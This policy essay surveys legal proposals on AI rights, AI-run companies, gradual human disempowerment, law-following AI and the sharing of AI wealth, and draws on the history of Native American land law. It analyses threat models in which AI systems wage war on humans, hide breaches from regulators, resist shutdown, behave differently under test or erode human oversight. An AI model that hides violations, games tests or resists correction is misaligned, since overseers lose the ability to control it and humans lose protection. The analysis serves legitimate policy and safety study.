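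The model also omits discounting, the practice of valuing a later gain less than an immediate one. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less to the parties than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 today, less than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too optimistic when they write that including discounting would generally mean only that more deals were needed. Their conclusion holds if deals come quickly enough, or grow enough in value, to outweigh the discount. A fast AI economy might meet that condition, but an AI system that expects to be replaced next year would discount later deals heavily.

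### What the model assumes

The argument depends on several conditions that may not hold.

- **Comparable power.** Each side must be able to hurt the other. Humans can control a weak AI without giving it rights, and an overwhelmingly strong AI can attack at almost no cost.
- **Repeated dealings with no known end.** If both sides know which deal will be the last, neither has future trade to protect at that point, and trust can unravel backwards from there.
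- **AI systems with goals.** The AI must want something over a long period, understand the consequences of its actions and respond to incentives. It need not be conscious.
- **Courts that still bind the stronger party.** Both sides must obey judgments that go against them.

The first condition can hold even if the AI is much stronger than humans. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better with a peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent. If the AI instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, the AI would expect about 93 per cent from fighting and humans about 5 per cent. Peace would still be possible, but it could leave humanity with between 5 and 7 per cent.

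The condition about courts is the hardest to meet. In the model, a party that breaks a contract gets 2 instead of 5 because a court makes it pay damages. If a powerful AI can ignore a judgment over one vaccine without starting a war, cheating yields 5 again and trade collapses. Humans would then have to treat small breaches as grounds for a large conflict, or put up with them. Salib and Goldstein reply that law would still help each side recognise that the other meant to cooperate. Their reply is plausible as long as humans can impose heavy losses on an AI that defies the courts.

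Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade discourages violence. Saumitra Jha found less religious violence in Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with one another. In a 1999 review, Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the reverse. But these studies concern relations between humans of similar ability. Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to show why traders need legal protection against violence. The Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent even though this damaged the country's trade. The case also shows that a powerful institution may prefer to take property when others bear most of the economic loss.

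### When people have little left to sell

Trade protects humans only while they have something the AI systems want. Land and computers would help at first, but humans can sell those only once. In the long run, the argument that trade protects humans relies mostly on their labour, and AI systems may eventually do every job better.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the idea of comparative advantage. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. In the same way, an AI system devoted to finding prime numbers might hire humans to maintain its servers, because it couldn't use the chips that controlled a repair robot to find primes.

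An AI gains by hiring humans only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI that lacks chips gains by hiring them. But people need energy to survive, so an AI that lacks energy might do better, in Salib and Goldstein's words, to "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose Anna leaves teaching to repair servers, and a robot would need an hour on an advanced chip to do what she does in an hour. If an hour on that chip is worth $50, the AI will pay her up to $50. If better software lets the robot do the job in a hundredth of that chip time, the most the AI will pay falls to 50 cents, and chip time would have to become a hundred times more valuable to bring it back to $50. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to find extremely valuable uses for chips, which would raise her pay. Progress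 in robotics would lower it, and their argument gives no reason to expect the first effect to be larger.

They suggest two ways to keep the balance. Regulators could stop AI systems from improving at some tasks in which humans still have an advantage, though this would mean losing whatever those improvements would have produced. Humans could also keep the means to harm an AI that attacks them, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. The second idea protects people who have nothing to sell, but it depends on a threat rather than on trade. The system could also go off by accident, or give an AI a reason to strike before it was ready.

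### Whether rights would speed the loss of human power

One objection is that rights let AI systems grow rich, and wealth would help them displace humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen if an AI of moderate power used its rights to become so strong that it no longer gained from trade or feared a war. They reply that in their model the same AI would attack almost at once if it had no rights, so granting them would at worst postpone the conflict.

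This reply depends on the first table. If war is nearly certain without rights, even a risky delay is attractive. But if AI systems mostly obey their owners, or developers learn to train them safely, war was already unlikely and the extra wealth mostly adds to the danger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models of the relationship are possible. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape, which is a good reason to study it but doesn't make it the most likely.

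The rights would also come with duties. AI systems could lose their legal protection if they improved themselves without human oversight, or if they bought weapons or political influence. Regulators could make them keep records of how they used their computing power. A court would set the penalty for a breach by how much it helped the AI become ungovernable, because the breach might not have caused any harm yet. Rights make such penalties possible, since an AI that can own money can be fined. But a regulator would have to notice the breach, and a capable AI would have good reason to hide it.

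Humans could also lose control gradually, without any AI system breaking the law. AI-run firms might outcompete human ones until they owned most of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax AI-run firms and share out the money. They add that humans would keep the vote and could ban AI from critical industries. The comparison with a few dominant companies is fair, but the reply relies on voters and legislatures staying independent of the richest firms. American companies began with property and contract rights and later won rights to free speech and religious exercise, so a short list of AI rights might also grow. Minnesota's amendment and Salib and Goldstein's proposal could work together here, by letting an AI system sell a vaccine but not pay for an election campaign.

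### A company that humans own and AI runs

Anyone who gives rights or duties to AI systems must be able to tell them apart. Arbel and colleagues begin with a hypothetical household in 2030 whose AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve the internet connection. The copies consult AI systems from other companies, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist when the FBI arrives. It is unclear how many AI agents took part, let alone which broke the law.

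Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its human owners would have to identify themselves, a requirement that Bayern's memberless company could not meet. Every official act would need a digital certificate unique to the company. An AI manager holding the certificate could pass on limited powers, for example by letting one assistant read emails and another spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an assistant could check its powers in a public register.

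If an A-corp's lending assistant cheated Anna, she would know which company to sue and who owned it. The company couldn't argue that the assistant had exceeded its authority, because anything an AI did with the certificate would count as the company's own act. Its managers would therefore have a reason to keep assistants with different goals away from its money. A company that gave access to the wrong assistants would lose money and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with consistent goals, which courts could influence with fines.

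Anna might still not recover her loss, because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, though they are open to stronger liability if experience shows a need for it. Ohio's bill, which would also stop an AI system from managing the company, could give her a better claim by making users liable. Lawmakers could combine the register with a requirement that each A-corp hold enough capital or insurance to pay its likely victims. Arbel and colleagues also want the law eventually to require registration whenever an AI system acts in public, because neither fraudsters nor their willing customers would choose registration.

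The A-corp does less to prevent war than the rights in the earlier model, because humans own everything in it. Even if the AI managers have goals of their own, the owner can take all the money as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a sensible owner might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets as it wished. But the AI would have no legal right to it, so an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's has only a weak reason to cooperate. The A-corp mainly helps courts hold someone responsible for what AI systems do.

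### Rights with an off-switch

A state can dissolve any company it has created, so an AI-run company raises no special difficulty about shutdown. A difficulty would arise if the law recognised an AI system as a natural person, a category that now contains only humans. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon assume that such a system would have a right to continue existing, comparable to a human's right to life. In their view, deleting the system would destroy it, whereas suspending it and saving its weights and current state would restrict only its liberty.

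Courts already allow governments to restrict liberty for public safety, for example through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory psychiatric care. These measures require a fair procedure but not the extreme justification needed for killing someone. Suspending an AI system may be milder than prison, because a suspended program, unlike a prisoner, does not live through the lost years.

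The distinction between suspending an AI system and destroying it is persuasive for short suspensions. A system paused for 30 years would still exist, but everyone it worked with might be gone and its goals might be out of reach. It could also be lost if nobody paid to store it. A fair law would need to require regular reviews and guarantee storage. It would also have to let officials suspend a system first and hold the hearing afterwards, as police do when they arrest someone, because a program can copy itself long before a judge can hear the case. Suspension would work only if officials could reach every copy.

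Alexander and Simon would probably limit natural personhood to systems that can reason morally and keep promises, and perhaps only to those that are also conscious. A system with dangerous goals would not qualify, so its rights could not prevent people from switching it off. But Alexander and Simon concede that such a system would presumably resist. Their proposal therefore addresses the objection that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system, but does little about the systems that people most want to switch off. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, propose giving AI systems rights because the systems' goals may conflict with ours, whereas Alexander and Simon reserve the fullest rights for systems whose goals are acceptable.

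The two proposals also differ in their reasons for granting rights. Salib and Goldstein leave aside whether an AI system can suffer, because nobody can yet establish this and its behaviour is easier to observe. By their reasoning, a harmless AI that suffered would get no rights, while a dangerous one that felt nothing would get the right to make contracts. Someone who cares about the moral status of digital minds would do the reverse. Ohio's bill would declare every AI system nonsentient, but a legislature's power to decide who may own property does not let it determine whether a system can feel pain.

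The reason for granting a right also affects how far an AI can rely on it. Salib and Goldstein say that humans would probably override AI rights after a frightening attack, and that this would matter less morally because the rights existed for human safety. This reassures humans but gives an AI less reason to trust the promise on which trade depends. Rights granted for the AI's own sake would be harder to withdraw and therefore more credible, but also more dangerous if the law had given them to the wrong system.

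Alexander and Simon suggest that courts might treat humans as a vulnerable class entitled to extra protection when their safety conflicts with an AI person's rights. This would help Anna as long as judges accepted it. But the cases on quarantine and detention, which allow one person to be detained for the safety of others, could also be used against her. If AI persons or enhanced humans came to control the courts, they might cite those cases to restrict her, on the grounds that unenhanced people were a danger on the roads or in the voting booth.

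## Protecting human votes, income and property as AI replaces human work

Nobody has to seize the courts for ordinary people to lose influence over them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose the ability to steer their economy, culture and government while their legal rights stayed in force and AI systems did roughly what their owners asked. Their argument rests on six claims:

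1. Economies, cultures and governments now give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because these institutions cannot run without human work, spending and consent.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harm to people, AI systems will pursue the reward more efficiently.
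5. Institutions affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes further losses easier to impose.
6. If enough of them drift away from human wishes together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events.

### Why institutions need people

Anna, the unenhanced schoolteacher, can buy coffee because growers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because a school needs her work. Governments need taxpayers like her, so they have a reason to keep people educated and healthy. They also need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Ideologies depend on people too, and one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think that these pressures matter more than elections, and that people overlook them because nobody has ever lived without them.

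Earlier machines did narrow tasks, and people did the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody had to know which sums to do. AI systems can increasingly do both, and an employer can copy them cheaply and run them all night. A firm that keeps its human staff on principle may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officers may fall behind its rivals. Once a job looks likely to disappear, people stop training for it, which makes them easier to replace.

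In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Voters might therefore be enjoying higher pay during the years when they have the most power to act.

Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes. A company that saves money by replacing staff with AI can similarly spend some of it lobbying against limits on doing so. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result and concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

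### How rights could survive and stop working

Anna can lose political power without anyone repealing her rights. She can still vote, but the minister she elects asks an AI system which bill to introduce, how to word it and what the existing law means. Protest is still legal, but automated police can predict the march, and the government no longer needs the marchers to go back to work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end point where humans keep their votes and formal authority, but the actual power lies with automated processes that operate whether or not humans participate.

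Changing course would also become harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI, restraining it brings greater visible losses, even if carrying on is more dangerous. It suggests that restraint would ideally let people keep using existing systems, so that they had less to give up.

The main evidence that a government's source of income matters comes from rentier states, which rely largely on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which supports taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that models process), predicts that governments that rely on AI revenue will likewise lose interest in citizens' needs. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the last two. Saudi Arabia is closer to a milder outcome, in which many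 citizens live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run.

Political scientists still dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic, and Norway is a counterexample. It was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If Norway's history is a guide, institutions that are strong before the money arrives can survive it, which is a reason to build protections early.

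### Whether votes would be enough

Arbel and colleagues rely on voters to tax AI-run companies and restrain them, for example by letting a company grow only as it builds a record of trustworthy conduct. Taxes might do less economic damage than they do now, because an AI system may not value leisure and so may have no reason to work less when its income is taxed.

Retired people do little paid work, yet political parties compete for their votes and governments protect their pensions. This offers some support for the view that the vote can protect people whose work is no longer needed. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and governments still need those workers. No democracy has ever run without its citizens' labour, so nobody knows how well the vote alone would protect them.

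Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution moves the problem instead of solving it. If Anna lives on a state payment funded by taxes on AI, she depends on the government more than it depends on her. This is a risk of redistribution, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail, and Anna would be even weaker with no income.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that any government can hold AI to account. Veitch argues that autonomous AI exercises a power that is neither legal nor illegal, partly because software is not a legal person and sanctions do not deter it. This seems overstated, since a court can fine the company that runs a model or order it to switch the model off. It is harder to answer Veitch's more practical point that governments buy security and surveillance systems from companies they are supposed to regulate, and may not want to expose or lose those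 systems. In 2021 the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data company, described its mission as becoming "the US government's central operating system".

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while human power erodes. Mass unemployment might provoke strikes, bans or a financial crisis long before people lost control. Any of these could halt the process, though a crisis could also bring to power a government that wanted automated police.

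### AI as subject, user and maker of law

Courts and legislatures are among the institutions people could lose. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles that AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals on their own, will increasingly play in the legal system.

AI agents are already subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with it or break it. Kolt's example is a start-up whose founder uses agents instead of staff. One agent copies data from websites whose terms may forbid it, and another writes forecasts that may amount to fraud. The agents also become users of law when they need contracts to buy data, or a court to get a refund from a supplier. They cannot yet sue in their own names, but people can act for them.

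AI agents threaten Anna most when they make and enforce laws. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI to draft laws nationally, and some American federal judges already use it for research and drafting. An agent that helps write or enforce the rules that apply to it can make them lenient. Kolt points to the document that guides Anthropic's Claude models, whose listed authors include five employees and "several Claude models".

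Such lawmaking could harm people even if no agent favoured itself. Rules might change too fast for anyone to know them, rest on reasoning that no human can follow, or require things no human can do. If an AI court expected every driver to foresee ten thousand possible hazards, Anna would be negligent each time she drove. Most agents will probably run on a few models, so the same bias or mistake could affect how a law is drafted, interpreted and enforced.

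AI could also enforce existing law far more strictly than people do. Suppose Anna drives slightly too fast on 200 days a year and gets a $100 fine once a decade, an average of $10 a year. If cameras and software caught her every time, she would pay $20,000 a year. Legislators would presumably lower the fine, but perfect enforcement is more dangerous when laws are unjust. People have often changed unjust laws by breaking them openly, and perfect enforcement could stop protesters before they attracted any support.

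Kolt calls the resulting loss of control "legal disempowerment". Rules meant to restrain AI offer little security if AI systems write them. Some scholars, including Salib and Goldstein, would give AI systems private rights to make humans safer, but Kolt warns that the systems could use those rights to shape the law against human interests, as companies sometimes have.

### An equal share of capital income

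If wages disappear, people will need another claim on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people and subsidise human work in important sectors. In 2021 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, proposed a national fund that would pay every adult citizen each year. The fund would annually collect 2.5 per cent of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5 per cent of the value of private land, in cash.

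The rounded estimates in the table show how much an equal share of all American capital income would be worth today. Employee pay and benefits make up about half of gross domestic income.

| | Trillion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Gross domestic income | 32.0 |
| Less employee pay and benefits | 15.9 |
| Less wear and tear on buildings and equipment | 5.5 |
| Less sales taxes, tariffs and similar charges | 2.3 |
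| Less income of the self-employed, which is largely pay for work | 2.3 |
| Profits, interest and rent | 6.0 |

The $6 trillion of capital income comes to roughly $17,500 for each of about 343 million residents. Employee pay and benefits come to about $46,000 per resident, so distributing all capital income would replace less than two-fifths of them. Some of the $6 trillion is not cash available to distribute, such as the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying to themselves. A 20 per cent levy is easier to imagine and would give each resident $3,500.

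Suppose AI does all the work, total output stays the same, and all pay goes to the owners of capital instead. Their income would rise to $21.9 trillion, or about $64,000 per resident, before the government takes anything for schools or defence. That would be enough to support everyone, but Anna would receive support only if the owners could not persuade the government to stop paying.

Alaska shows how such a promise can weaken. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete for money with other state spending. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payment to residents. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

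Giving people their own shares would be harder to reverse than a yearly payment, but a fixed set of shares can become a small part of total wealth. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to industrialists, though they started with most of the wealth. Suppose humans own half of all capital and their half grows by 3 per cent a year, while the half that AI systems control grows by 20 per cent. After 20 years, humans would own less than 5 per cent of the total. A legal claim to a percentage of all capital income would avoid this, because it would grow with the whole economy.

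*Position* recommends passing a token tax before governments lose their reasons to adopt one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that agreements to share power after human-level AI are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. A company is also more likely to promise a share of its future profits while it still doubts that it will win.

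### Limits on ownership and political spending

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limiting how far AI can own assets and take part in markets. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that enforced such limits alone might also fall behind countries whose people had less control.

A narrower option is to restrict political spending by AI systems. A possible model is the federal law that bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving or spending money to influence American elections. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld that ban as applied to two foreigners living in New York. The lower court had reasoned that a country may keep people outside its political community from influencing how it governs itself. Congress could likewise define money that an AI system controls as coming from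 outside that community.

The hard cases would involve companies with human owners. American companies may spend unlimited amounts on political speech if they act independently of candidates. If Anna's former employer lets an AI system decide which candidates to support, its owners will call the decision theirs. A law could require a named human to choose each recipient and amount, but that person might just approve the system's list. A cap on what any company may spend would work better because nobody would have to establish who made the decision, but the Supreme Court currently interprets the First Amendment as forbidding such a cap.

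### Offices and votes kept for humans

Kulveit and colleagues want regulation that mandates human oversight of critical decisions, along with faster and more representative democratic procedures. The case for reserving the vote for humans is that if every copy of a program could vote, whoever could pay for the most computing power would control elections. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, and a company with enough computers could run more copies of a single program than that.

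Reserving votes and offices for humans is easy to write into law, because a register of citizens already excludes software. Making sure the people in those offices still make the decisions is much harder. A human finance minister who cannot follow the budget is in the same position as a loan officer who reviews a score without knowing the reasons for it, but without the appeal process that a loan decision can have.

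Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems, or what they produce, to be highly understandable to humans. For example, Parliament could refuse to pass any bill that a panel of ordinary citizens could not explain after studying it for a day. This would rule out some good laws, which might be acceptable. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests as quickly as other AI systems act. A delegate could help Anna respond to a thousand-page consultation, but she could hardly tell whether it represented her faithfully.

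### AI systems that obey the law

Another way to protect humans would be for developers to design AI agents that obey human law, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons, an idea that *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies as the proposal's central innovation.

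Requiring AI agents to obey the law matters most inside government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that nobody should entrust agents with government power before verifying that they will obey the law even when told not to. A president who wants to jail opponents illegally now needs officers willing to do it, and some would refuse. Automating the officers' work would remove that check, and agents that refused illegal orders would partly replace it.

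In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) extend the approach beyond obeying particular rules. They suggest that AI systems could also use courts' methods of interpretation in situations the rules do not cover, and that developers could use legal concepts as models for building trust and cooperation. They describe the result as a "lower bound" for safe conduct. Even obeying rules involves choices, such as which country's law an agent should follow when its servers, its user and the person it affects are in three different countries.

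Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the law sometimes improves its behaviour. But more capable agents might hide their violations, and current ones often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. An agent could also obey every rule and still do great harm. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws with the goal of "maximum profit legally". The AI would probably find loopholes that no human would notice.

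The proposal also protects Anna only as well as the law does. If a legislature lawfully stopped her income or took her house, law-following agents would carry out the decision. Human police have sometimes refused to enforce lawful but cruel orders, but a perfectly obedient force would enforce them. Developers could also train agents to refuse to take part in grave injustice, but then the developers would decide what counts as unjust.

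### Whether more capable minds would respect property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future machines. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs neighbours who respect property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans, Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

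*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from the opposite intuition, that creatures able to take human property would seem to gain by doing so whenever it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus the value of anything its owner might produce with it. Suppose an AI firm could earn $50,000 a year from Anna's land and wants nothing she makes. On this reasoning, her land is safe only if taking it costs the firm more than $50,000 a year.

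In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that seizing people's property could be very costly to those who seize it. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide up their wealth of about $1 trillion. One reason they don't is that other owners would fear being next, and investment would collapse. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if they had no use for human work.

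Guive names conditions under which this restraint would fail. If a single system were dominant, there would be no other owners for it to frighten. Systems that could coordinate almost perfectly would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and they might also settle on a rule that protects only AI owners. Guive thinks a single dominant system is unlikely, and puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent.

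The rule that protects only AI owners is the most serious threat, because it may not frighten the owners it protects. They would worry about being next only if the line between victims and everyone else might move, and the line between humans and AIs is clearer than most. Guive replies that mixed human and AI companies would blur that line, and that giving AI systems property would leave them less reason to unite against humans.

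Even secure property rights would not protect everyone. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, so many people would enter the retirement Hanson describes with almost nothing. Those who owned more could still lose it lawfully through taxes or compulsory purchase, or be unable to afford electricity because AI firms had bid up the price.

### A historical comparison: Native American land

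The long history of American law on Native land shows what can happen when a more powerful society promises to protect the property of a weaker one. The comparison is useful because Native nations faced a state with more people, more weapons and control of the courts. It compares legal methods and does not imply that Native people had less ability.

In 1790 Congress declared sales of Native land invalid unless the parties made them in a public treaty under federal authority. The rule was meant to prevent fraud and the wars that followed it, and a later version is still in force. It protected Native land from some buyers, though slowly. New York bought about 100,000 acres from the Oneida in 1795 without federal approval, and in 1985 the Supreme Court held that the Oneida could sue over the sale. A 2005 ruling made such claims much harder to win.

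The federal government, however, could approve its own purchases. In a private letter of 1803, President Thomas Jefferson hoped that influential Native people would run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay them. Trade became a way for the stronger side to acquire the weaker side's property, although it is supposed to give the stronger side a reason for peace. In the 1830s the government forced the Cherokee and other nations to move west. Guive argues that this was harmful to Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers. Even if it was, settlers' property stayed secure enough for the economy to grow quickly. Americans protected the property of some groups and not others, and most owners in the protected groups did not fear that they would be next to lose theirs.

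US courts developed the idea that the federal government was a trustee for Native American tribes. In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the relation of the tribes to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". This gave the government duties to protect the tribes, and also a great deal of control over them. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty and dispose of tribal land without the tribe's consent, and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith.

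Congress used this control in the General Allotment Act of 1887, which divided reservations into family plots on the theory that private ownership would turn Native people into independent farmers. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years so that the owner could not sell or lose it. The government also opened "surplus" land to settlers. Native landholdings fell by 65 per cent, from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Of the 90 million acres lost, some 60 million went as surplus or through further cessions, and individual owners lost most of the rest after their plots left the trust.

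The way plots left the trust is directly relevant to Anna. From 1906, officials could end the protection early for anyone they judged "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". Competent owners could sell their land, but they also had to pay tax on it and could lose it for debt. Officials declared some people competent without their consent, and in 1917 began to treat less than half Native ancestry as sufficient evidence of competence. Owners judged incompetent kept their land but needed official permission to sell or lease it. In both cases, officials decided whether the owner was competent. The government also managed the income from trust land, and kept such poor accounts that in 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement with the owners.

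Lawmakers would face the same choice with a guaranteed share of AI wealth. If Anna could sell her share, a clever lender might persuade her to part with it for a fraction of its value. If she couldn't, she would have a secure income but could not use the share to buy a house or start a school. A rule that let her sell once an official found her competent would bring back the test that led many Native owners to lose their land.

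Even a well-meaning guardian, human or AI, could leave people powerless. Alexis de Tocqueville feared a mild, orderly power that would look after citizens while keeping them in "perpetual childhood". *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would have an incentive to become such a power. If the system treats human interference as a loss of welfare, it can better achieve its goal by making people less able to overrule it. People might then be healthy and solvent but unable to change its decisions.

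A later settlement with Native people avoided part of this problem. In 1971 Congress settled land claims in Alaska by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, largely to new companies with Native shareholders. The law initially barred shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely, but let each company's shareholders vote to lift it. Nobody has to test a shareholder's competence, and the people the ban protects decide together whether to keep it. Human-owned shares in AI companies could work the same way, although Congress could still repeal the ban.
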